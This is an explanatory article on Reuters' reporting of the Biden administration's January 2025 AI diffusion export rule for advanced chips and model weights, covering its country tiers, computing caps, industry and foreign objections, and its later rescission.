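# David Shepardson and Reuters' reporting on the Biden AI diffusion rule and its rescission

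## David Shepardson, Reuters and US chip export controls

The AI diffusion rule, officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, was a US export regulation that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule required licenses worldwide, with exceptions, for the most advanced AI chips, capped the number that most countries could buy, and introduced the first export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026.

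For long stretches of those two years there was no official text to read, and the public relied on what news agencies could find out. Reuters was one of the main ones. Although David Shepardson covers technology regulation for Reuters in Washington, the name that recurs on its coverage is that of Karen Freifeld, a colleague in New York.

### Shepardson's beat and the byline record

Shepardson is a correspondent in Reuters' Washington bureau. According to Prowly's *David Shepardson*, an entry in a database of journalists, he covers automobiles, politics, technology, and transport and logistics. The reports in Insurance Journal's *Articles by David Shepardson* fit that description, covering a federal agency's questions to the robotaxi company Waymo, mass flight cancellations, and General Motors' cuts to electric-vehicle production. He writes about China mostly when reporting on regulators.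 On 27 October 2021, for instance, iTnews ran his report that the Federal Communications Commission had revoked the authorisation of China Telecom's US unit, citing national security.

*Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (Shepardson, 2025) is the signed report that comes closest to covering the diffusion rule. Dated 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, it covers the end of a 2023 order that had required developers of risky AI systems to share their safety-test results with the government. One sentence, well down the story, mentions that the Commerce Department had issued new restrictions on AI chip exports the week before, and that Nvidia and others in the industry had criticised them. Trump could revoke the executive order with a signature because it was a presidential directive, but the diffusion rule was a separate Commerce Department regulation and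 remained in place that day.

Apart from that sentence, no Reuters report on the rule is known to carry Shepardson's name, either as a byline or as a contributor credit. The main reports are these:

- 13 December 2024: *Major cloud providers could get key role in AI chip access*. Alexandra Alper and Karen Freifeld.
- 7 January 2025: a report on an industry letter against the coming rule. Karen Freifeld.
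- 13 January 2025: *US tightens its grip on AI chip flows across the globe* (2025). Karen Freifeld.
- 13 January 2025: an explainer on how the rule would work, from Reuters (2025). No byline in the University of Michigan's listing.
- 7 May 2025: *Trump administration will rescind Biden-era AI chip export curbs* (2025). Arsheeya Bajwa.
- 7–8 May 2025: *Trump administration to rescind and replace Biden-era global AI chip export curbs* (2025). Karen Freifeld and Arsheeya Bajwa.
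- 8 May 2025: *AI execs say US must increase exports, improve infrastructure to beat China*. Alexandra Alper and Jody Godoy.
- 6 March 2026: *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (2026). Alexandra Alper and Stephen Nellis.
- 16 November 2026: *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Reuters only, in the Korea Times copy; Karen Freifeld signed the agency's report dated 17 November.

A Washington regulation reporter would be most likely to have contributed to two of these reports. The 8 May report covers a Senate hearing at which AI executives testified, and the copy with full credits names Alper, Godoy and three editors. The 7 January report is about lobbying and carries Freifeld's byline. Neither report's credits fully rule out a contribution from Shepardson. The copy of Freifeld's main January report on the financial site Investing.com has a byline but no list of contributors at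 the foot, where Reuters would credit a colleague for minor help. Shepardson may have helped with it, but there is no evidence that he did.

### How a wire report works

Reuters is a wire service, so it supplies finished reports to other publishers, who can print a story whole, trim it, or give it a new headline. The same story may therefore exist in a dozen versions, and a reader deciding how far to trust one has to check where its facts came from.

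Some facts in Reuters' reporting come from officials speaking on the record. On 13 January 2025, Freifeld quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, and anyone could compare the report with the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), published the same day. Other facts come from documents the public cannot see. In March 2026, Alper and Nellis described a possible new licensing framework from "a document seen by Reuters" and warned that the rules could still change.

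In their December 2024 exclusive, Alper and Freifeld cited two unnamed people "familiar with the draft plan" who said Washington would make companies such as Google and Microsoft gatekeepers for AI chips worldwide. The companies would have to report key information to the US government and keep Chinese users away from the chips. In return, they could offer AI computing through their overseas cloud services without a licence. The version of Reuters' *Google, Microsoft, Other Cloud Providers Could Get Key Role* (2024) that the Indian site Republic World ran traces the idea to a national security agreement Microsoft signed in April 2024 so that it could supply AI technology to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates.

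The exclusive was largely accurate. The rule published a month later let large cloud companies apply for a global authorisation, with security and reporting duties, after which they would need no further licences for AI chips. The timing was slightly off, since the sources expected a release as soon as December. Bloomberg was also covering the story. The law firm Freshfields points to its report of 14 October 2024 on official talks about capping chip sales to countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Bloomberg also published a detailed account of the plan days before the rule came out, which Fortune (2025) reprinted, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 1% in late trading after the account appeared. Reuters' December report mainly added the role of the cloud companies.

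Wire reporters also expand a story during the day. On 7 May 2025 Bajwa, in Bengaluru, published a single sentence relaying a Bloomberg report that the administration planned to rescind the rule. Soon afterwards Bajwa and Freifeld reported confirmation from a Commerce Department spokesperson, who called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". In a longer version, they added that officials thought the rule unenforceable, disliked how it sorted countries into tiers, and had no timetable for a replacement.

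The January report changed in a similar way, and one addition was important. Air Freight News' *US tightens its grip on AI chip flows across the globe* preserves an early version, written before US markets opened. It quotes Nvidia's complaint that the White House was clamping down on technology already found in "mainstream gaming PCs". That version gives only Nvidia's account, but in the later one Freifeld adds that the restrictions do not apply to gaming chips.

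The byline is the part of a story most often lost when another site republishes it. The South African site TechCentral ran Shepardson's report of 20 January as "By Agency Staff" and named him only in the last line, next to the copyright notice. The Deccan Chronicle's copy, Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025), has the agency's name in place of the reporter's. This is probably partly because a news site's publishing system has one author field, and it is simplest to fill it with the supplier's name. The Korea Times, for example, files its wire copy under a single account called Reuters. The reporters' names then appear only in the text, above the first paragraph or in brackets after the last one, and an editor who trims either end removes them. Freifeld and Alper's *Major cloud providers could get AI chip access gatekeeping role* (2024) kept its byline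 on the Australian site techpartner.news, but the site rewrote the headline and dated the story four days after the original, so a search for the original headline or date could easily miss it.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres use in large numbers to train and run AI models. Nvidia makes most of them. US officials have restricted them both for military reasons and to preserve the American lead in technology. Freifeld summarised the military concern as AI's potential to help develop biological and other weapons, carry out cyberattacks and conduct surveillance. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes a policy, going back to 2018, of sustaining the American lead in advanced chips and the AI that depends on them while slowing China's progress, including in defence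 and intelligence. The two aims are hard to separate in practice, because the chip that trains a commercial chatbot can also be used in a military laboratory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which set out which goods and technologies need an export licence to leave the country. A licence covers a given item going to a given country, buyer or use. Some shipments can go without one if they meet the conditions of a licence exception.

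A headline that says chips "need a licence" leaves open whether anyone will get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides how strictly to review applications, and it can change that policy without changing the list of controlled goods. It moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, provided that sellers met certain security requirements (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Such changes can have a large effect. A House committee found that the government had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

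The main series of controls on China began in October 2022, and the Biden administration tightened them roughly once a year. The law firm King & Spalding lists further rules in October 2023, October 2024 and December 2024. In 2023 the United States extended its controls beyond China to dozens of other countries "to head off circumvention", according to Law360's *Feds Block More Exports Of AI Chips To China*.

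The Biden administration issued several chip controls in its last weeks. On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List, its register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled US goods. It also widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule, through which the United States claims control over some goods made abroad with American technology, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The December measures also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips depend on. The diffusion rule followed in the second week of January, along with a rule on the checks that chip foundries must make. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* calls the December package a "bombshell", but notes that the first Trump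 administration also made major changes to chip controls in its last months.

### The worry about third countries

By then officials were less worried about direct sales to China than about indirect routes. The simplest is smuggling, in which a dealer lawfully buys chips in a country with few restrictions and ships them on. Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) that it and other news organisations had documented controlled chips still reaching China. The bill would have made companies like Nvidia build location-verification technology into their chips before exporting them.

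Remote access is harder to police. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and train its models over the internet without any chip crossing the Chinese border. Sullivan defended the rule as making it hard for rivals "to use smuggling and remote access" (Dawn, 2025). A Chinese company can also set up a subsidiary abroad to buy the chips. BIS issued guidance against this in 2026, and a spokesperson said it only clarified licence requirements dating from 2023. But The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026) says the Commerce Department itself created the opening when it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule.

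Demand for computing was growing so fast that American companies had to build data centres abroad, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, but each new one gave chips or computing power another way to leak. Controls meant to stop the leaks would therefore also affect countries that had no dispute with the United States. A month before the rule appeared, Lin and Fitch (2024) reported in *U.S. prepares AI chip restrictions to close China's backdoor access* that it was aimed at China but would restrict sales in other parts of the world and threatened to cause conflict there.

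### What an interim final rule is

US agencies usually propose a regulation, collect public comments and then issue a final version. An interim final rule takes legal effect first, and the agency considers comments afterwards. BIS issued the diffusion rule in this form. It released the rule on 13 January 2025, published it officially two days later, and gave the public until 15 May to comment.

As Freshfields explained, the rule technically took effect on 15 January, and BIS would enforce it from 15 May. The press mostly wrote, loosely, that it would "take effect" after 120 days, as did Raimondo. Bajwa and Freifeld correctly wrote in the short version of their May report that companies were expected to comply from 15 May, but in the longer version they wrote that the rule was "set to take effect" on that date.

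Which description was right made little difference to a company planning its shipments, but it mattered to the new administration. A proposal can lapse if nobody finishes it, whereas a rule in effect stays in the regulations until the agency publishes something to remove it. BIS acknowledged this in May 2025, when it told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of rescission later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. In earlier remarks reported by Export Compliance Daily, Raimondo said she hoped Trump's team would make full use of the comment period, and "I fully expect the next administration may make changes".

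## The January 2025 rule: country tiers, chip caps and model weights

The diffusion rule fills about forty pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, including long lists of product codes. It determined what a company could buy mainly by where the company was headquartered and how much computing power it wanted.

Before January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and some other countries. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) shifted the focus to large numbers of chips going to any country. Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of chips working together for months. BIS reasoned that controlling where large clusters went could slow the spread of such models while leaving most ordinary sales alone. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic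 Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet from the same day, adds the commercial aim that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

### The three country groups

The exceptions to the worldwide licence requirement sorted countries into three groups, which the press called tiers. (Some early reports swapped the numbers of the last two.)

Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). BIS chose places whose governments already worked to keep chips from reaching rivals, and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company based in Tier 1 could buy as many chips as it liked for use there, without a licence.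 It first had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to firms from outside the group, and not to rent those firms enough computing power to train a model that the rule controlled.

Location alone was not enough to qualify. A data centre in Frankfurt with a Saudi parent company, for example, could not use the exception.

Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of them, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing restrictions on this group. It reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", so applicants should expect a refusal. The same policy covered companies from these countries wherever they operated.

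All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Buyers there could still get advanced chips through several routes, but only in limited amounts.

### Counting chips in TPP

The rule sets its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, because a limit on the number of chips would mean little when one chip can do the work of several older ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as

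TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets usually quote operations per second, which already includes this doubling, so in practice the result is the advertised speed times the bit length. If a chip runs at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

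The worldwide licence requirement covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length of 8 gives about 15,800 TPP, more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

The chip counts in news reports are conversions from these units. The rule allowed each Tier 2 country 790 million TPP and each small buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, so in H100s:

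- 790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips for a country
- 26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 chips for a small buyer

The limits for approved data-centre operators, described below, all come to round numbers of chips, from 40,000 to 320,000, when divided by 15,825, which is very close to the H100's exact score. BIS therefore almost certainly settled on a number of H100s first and then converted it.

Because the limits were set in total processing performance (TPP), they also allowed fewer chips as chips improved. The national cap, equivalent to 50,000 H100s, would cover 25,000 chips that were twice as powerful.

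### Getting chips into a Tier 2 country

The simplest route was an exception for small orders, called Low Processing Performance, which let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's signed statement that it was within the limit. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, the seller also had to notify BIS beforehand. The limit applied to the ultimate parent, so a company could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

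For anything larger, the seller could apply for an export licence. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027, and would refuse after that. The cap was the same for every Tier 2 country, so India had the same allowance as Iceland. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Small orders apparently did not count either, since the regulation describes the total as the chips BIS had licensed.

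A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the US government that it would protect the chips. BIS created a list for countries that had done so, but it was empty when the rule came out.

The other routes were for "validated end users", data-centre operators that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS granted two forms of approval, national and universal.

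A national approval covered one company in one country, and was open to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3. Each company had its own allowance, separate from the national cap, and several could operate in the same country. The allowance rose over time:

| Period | Limit per company, per country (TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
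| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

These limits are running totals, not the number of new chips allowed each quarter. BIS set them to keep each operator about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size the agency thought the most advanced models would need.

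A universal approval was for companies based in Tier 1, such as the big American cloud providers. One approval let a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, within limits on how it spread its computing power around the world:

- no more than 25% outside Tier 1
- no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

An American operator therefore had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and partner countries combined. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could put up to 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, with up to 70,000 in any one. That is more than the 50,000 the country could import under licence, so for many Tier 2 countries the most likely source of a very large data centre was an American company.

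AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial plain-text copy of the regulation, lists the strict security conditions that both kinds of operator had to meet. Data centres had to meet the standards behind FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security level for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also had to remove advanced Chinese chips from their supply chains and report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year. National operators had to report their customers as well.

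### A buyer who wants 10,000 chips

If a Brazilian company wanted 10,000 H100s for a data centre in São Paulo, the order would total 158 million TPP, at 15,800 TPP per chip.

The small-order exception would be of little help, because at about 1,700 chips a year the company would not complete its order until the sixth calendar year.

An ordinary licence is more promising. The seller applies with a signed purchase order, and BIS presumes approval if Brazil still has room under its cap. The licence generally lasts one year. But the order uses up a fifth of Brazil's three-year allowance, so after five orders of this size, a sixth buyer gets nothing unless the Brazilian government reaches an agreement with Washington. BIS planned to publish running totals for each country, and buyers would have had good reason to apply early.

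The company could instead seek approval as a national operator. Even the first quarter's allowance is four times what it needs, and none of it counts against Brazil's cap. The difficulty is meeting the security conditions and possibly getting the Brazilian government involved. The regulation is inconsistent about the government's role. In one paragraph BIS says it may seek assurances from the host government before approving an operator, but in another it makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. A company with a single order for 10,000 chips would probably try for a licence first, and apply for operator status only if it expected to keep growing.

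The company could also rent computing time from an American operator with universal approval that built data centers in Brazil. The conditions let operators rent out chips to run any model, but not to train one above the rule's threshold for model weights.

### The control on model weights

The rule created a new entry on the US control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models. It did so because weights are computer files rather than physical goods like chips, which customs officers can count, and there is no practical way to recover a stolen copy. BIS also noted that someone with the weights can more easily remove a model's safeguards, such as those that stop a chatbot from helping to design a chemical weapon.

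The entry covers models whose training took 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for capability, because models generally improve as developers spend more of it, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. In the simple case that the Bureau of Industry and Security works through, the total is

operations = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of training data. Each piece takes about two operations per weight to pass through the model, and another four to work out how the weights should change. By this formula a model with one trillion weights would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

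Later fine-tuning also counted towards the total. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single AI model, the developer had to add the operations used to produce that data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. Otherwise a company could have done most of the computation in one model, used its output to train a second, and exported the second as a model below the threshold.

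At 40% of peak speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to reach the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, while 50,000 would need only about two months. The small-order limit therefore kept a buyer far from the frontier, but the national cap did so only if several buyers shared it or the frontier advanced. BIS was relying at least partly on the frontier advancing, because it expected the leading developers to keep increasing the scale of their training several times over each year.

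Exporting weights above the threshold required a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume denial for any recipient based outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 were exempt from the licence requirement and could store the weights in any country outside Tier 3 if the site met the security conditions. One condition was that the weights be kept on dedicated machines that no other organisation used. Through a new Foreign Direct Product Rule, BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers had produced abroad on advanced chips subject to its export controls, so a French company could need American permission to export a closed model from France. Using a model over the internet needed no licence, because the weights stay where they are.

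The control applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, in keeping with the general exclusion of published information from US export controls. It also knew of no open model above the threshold at the time. It judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for now, citing as examples small research groups studying AI safety and small firms building translation tools.

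The rule exempted open models, and there is little point in guarding a closed model when a better one is free to download. BIS therefore let the threshold for closed models rise. A closed model was exempt if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need, using the best published methods, to match the most capable open model on common benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, closed models trained with fewer would be exempt. The threshold could not fall again when training methods became more efficient. The rule's introduction describes the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open one, but the test compares training computation, so a closed model that took a lot of computation to train but performed badly could still need a licence.

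Developers who built on an open model were also exempt up to a limit, but the document gives two figures for it. The introduction allows 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> additional operations, while the control-list entry allows 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Both instead allow 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, if that is higher. Only the entry has legal force, so the larger figure should be the right one.

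### The Reuters report of 13 January

Freifeld's report for Reuters named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries to which exports would remain blocked. All four are in Tier 3, but so are Macau and 18 other countries, including Belarus, Cambodia, Iraq and Venezuela. A reader who saw only those four names could reasonably have concluded that Cambodia faced a cap, when it faced a presumption of denial.

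The sentence about gaming chips that Freifeld added to the later version is more accurate. Chips below 4,800 TPP that are not designed or marketed for data centres fall outside the control. More powerful gaming chips could go to Tier 1 and Tier 2 buyers without a licence. For Tier 3, the exporter had to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead so it could review the shipment.

Freifeld, like most of the press, reported that the rule would take effect after 120 days, but that was the deadline for compliance. The official text gives 13 January 2025 as the effective date, while Freshfields gave 15 January, and it allows until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security was itself inconsistent, as its web page on the rule, *Advanced Compute Resources*, gives the date of publication as the effective date.

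BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that exports would count against the national caps from the day the rule took effect, so a Tier 2 country could in principle have used up part of its allowance before anyone had to comply. But the regulation itself counts only chips that BIS had licensed, and before 15 May exporters could still send chips to many Tier 2 countries without a licence.

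## Objections from Nvidia, Oracle and foreign governments, and the case for the rule

Companies began attacking the diffusion rule before BIS published it, because drafts had leaked. Some of their complaints concerned provisions that BIS changed or that the companies had read too broadly. The hardest complaint to settle was their forecast that buyers who could not get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones.

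### Nvidia's statement

On 13 January 2025, NVIDIA published a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. Finkle wrote that the outgoing administration had drafted the rule in secret and "without proper legislative review", and that the rule would restrict mainstream computing and weaken American competitiveness while doing nothing for security.

The complaint about mainstream computing has some basis. Nvidia's top gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, scores about 5,300 TPP, above the 4,800 threshold, so a gaming PC could have as much computing power as some controlled data-centre chips. But the rule limited data-centre chips, not gaming cards.

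As for legislative review, BIS issued the rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from the usual duty to publish a proposal first, though BIS could have published one anyway. "In secret" is fair in that the public never saw an official draft, but Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle knew enough to lobby against the rule, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake. It earned more abroad than in the United States, and its shares were down about 5% on the morning of the announcement.

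### Oracle and the cloud

The most detailed criticism came from Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, which rents out computing from data centres around the world. *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), a blog post of 5 January, responded to a leaked draft of the rule. Glueck agreed that the government should control the training of the most advanced models and the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. But Glueck argued that most AI chips abroad sit in ordinary cloud data centres and run software for banks, hospitals and shops, and that the cloud company owns the chips and knows where they are. On this argument, a cluster big enough to train a frontier model uses too much electricity to hide, so BIS could have written a rule for those few sites and left the rest alone.

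This works better against smuggling than against remote access. A cloud company can prevent remote access only if it also knows who the customer is and what the customer is running.

BIS changed some of what Glueck criticised. The published rule gave companies 120 days to comply, up from 60 in the draft. Glueck had also said the small-order exception set country limits so low that they were almost meaningless, but the final text gave each buyer its own yearly allowance.

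Glueck still thought the final version was worse. *America Last?* (Glueck, 2025), posted on 4 February, focused on the 25% total and 7% per-country limits for operators with universal approval. Glueck divided 25 by 7 to get 3.57 and concluded that the rule "effectively shrinks 143 countries down to three and a half". That conclusion holds only for an operator that puts the full 7% in each country it enters. An operator with the equivalent of a million H100s could instead put 10,000 in each of 25 countries, and its competitors could build in others.

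Glueck's objection to the percentage limits is harder to answer. An operator that installed more chips in the United States, even for video games or office software, could then send more to Saudi Arabia. But if a given number of chips in one country is dangerous, it is dangerous no matter how many the operator has at home. The percentages served the aim of keeping most computing power in the United States and partner countries, but did little to limit how much any particular country could have.

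Glueck also found a practical problem in the security conditions. FedRAMP High requires data centres to be under American jurisdiction, so by Glueck's account no foreign data centre complied with it. BIS can hardly have meant to apply that requirement to an approval for building abroad, and would presumably have had to waive it.

### The trade groups and the missing proposal

On 7 January the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, wrote to Raimondo. Reuters obtained the letter, and Freifeld reported on it the same day. Jason Oxman, the group's chief executive, objected to the administration's insistence on finishing such a complex rule before Trump's inauguration. He warned that the rule would arbitrarily limit American companies' sales and cede the market to competitors, and asked BIS to issue it as a proposal.

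In SIIA's *AI Export Control IFR Coalition Letter* (2024), ITI and four other associations had already asked the administration to reconsider. On the day the rule came out, ITI and five other associations complained to Biden in NFTC's *Final Association Letter on Export Controls to POTUS* (2025) that industry had not been consulted. The signatories included the National Association of Manufacturers, so the opposition extended beyond technology companies.

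Raimondo responded by pointing to the 120-day comment period, which ran into the next administration. Senior officials also argued that the competition with China left no time to wait. Neither argument fully answers the objection, because Trump's officials could have let a proposed rule lapse but had to act to rescind an interim final one. That may well have been one reason the Biden administration issued it as an interim final rule, though no official said so publicly.

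### Microsoft's middle position

Microsoft opposed the caps even though it was likely to receive a universal approval, which would have let it build in countries where local companies faced them. In late February 2025 its president, Brad Smith, set out the company's position in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*.

Smith wanted to keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers used AI, and asked that the Commerce Department have enough resources to enforce them. But Smith wrote that customers in Tier 2 countries doubted Microsoft could supply them in future and would turn to other suppliers. Smith called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared the danger to China's rise in 5G mobile networks a decade earlier.

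The requirement to keep half its computing power in the United States was probably not a problem for Microsoft. The company planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, and expected most of its computing power to remain there. The limits on Tier 2 countries were a bigger problem because Microsoft had large operations in several of them and had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland.

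The big cloud companies disagreed about what was wrong with the rule. Oracle thought the security conditions were unworkable and wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again. Microsoft would have accepted much of the rule without the caps.

### The European Union, Poland and Switzerland

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said it should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. Members of the European Parliament complained that putting ten member states in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2 threatened the single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). For example, a company could have brought any number of chips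 into Germany but would have needed one of the limited Tier 2 routes to install them in neighboring Poland.

Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said Poland was using less than 10% of the new limit, or fewer than 5,000 H100s. He said the cap would not slow the country's AI development that year or the next, but he saw a problem in the longer term. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) also quotes the computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, who took the rule to mean that Tier 2 countries should forget about developing their own superintelligence. His reading was probably too pessimistic about the near future, because a country's full cap was enough to train a model above the rule's threshold.

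Poland mainly wanted an explanation, which its embassy in Washington requested in January. In March, Standerski told Reuters' Barbara Erling that the Biden administration had been unable to give a specific reason. He called the decision "irresponsible" and thought there was a good chance that Trump's officials would move Poland into Tier 1.

Switzerland's economics minister, Guy Parmelin, also asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow his country's development, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. Glueck wrote that both countries had been on the draft list of trusted partners and dropped off it within about two weeks. BIS had published general criteria for the list, but an excluded country could not tell from them which one it had failed. The Swiss government later hired the Washington lobbying firm Akin Gump,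 and Swissinfo linked the contract to the chip restrictions.

CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, calculated that the national cap would allow Switzerland about 16,500 latest-generation chips, each roughly three times as powerful as an H100. It thought the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of them. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, already had the 10,752 chips it needed for the time being, and none of them counted towards the cap. Its managers worried about an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, after the period for which BIS had set the cap.

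### The case for the rule

Raimondo and Sullivan defended the rule as a way to share AI with partner countries while keeping control of its most sensitive part. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), Sullivan said the rule would ensure that the infrastructure for training frontier models stayed in the United States and closely allied countries. He also told reporters that it gave other countries "incentives" to use trusted vendors, according to IndustryWeek's *US announces new restrictions on AI chip exports*. A data-centre operator that accepted guards, audits and reporting could get far more chips than one that did not. Microsoft wanted to keep these conditions, which suggests that at least some operators would have accepted them.

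The plan had support from both parties in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of a House committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, backed it on 2 January and asked for stricter limits on dealings with Chinese companies. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), they argued that the United States needed a global response because China obtained American chips through foreign subsidiaries and overseas cloud services.

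Later evidence supports the officials' worry about third countries. David Feith, a former Trump administration official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, testified to a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's computing power and more than 13 times a Tier 2 country's cap. Feith also described a federal indictment over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia.

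A national cap would have limited how much could leak through a country like Malaysia. It would not have stopped smuggling, and smugglers might have switched to the small-order exception by setting up seemingly unrelated companies, each with its own allowance. The estimate also does not show that BIS needed to cap countries such as Switzerland. Feith wanted tighter controls on smuggling and remote access, but thought the Trump administration had some good reasons to stop enforcing the diffusion rule.

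### Whom Reuters quoted

In the main Reuters report of 13 January, Freifeld quoted Raimondo and Sullivan supporting the rule and Nvidia and Oracle opposing it. Freifeld also quoted China's Commerce Ministry, which promised to protect the country's "legitimate rights and interests", and Meghan Harris, a national security official in the first Trump administration, who said the rule's effectiveness now depended on the incoming team. The report gave the administration and the industry about equal weight, but included no comment from the governments of the roughly 120 countries that faced caps.

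The report of 7 January had been more one-sided, partly because the Commerce Department and the White House had not immediately responded. In it, ITI, Oracle and the Semiconductor Industry Association all opposed the rule. Erling's report from Warsaw in March, to which Freifeld contributed, finally gave readers the view of a country subject to the rule's caps, though it called the rule a "law" when it was a regulation that Congress had not voted on.

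Freifeld corrected Nvidia on gaming chips but included no reply to Oracle's claim that the rule would give most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Official texts could not have settled Oracle's claim, because it depended on how many chips China could make.

### Could capped buyers have turned to China?

The Swiss complaint and Oracle's forecast are hard to reconcile. Swissinfo noted that no other country came close to producing latest-generation chips, so a capped buyer would have had to go without them. If Oracle was right, the buyer would have turned to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips.

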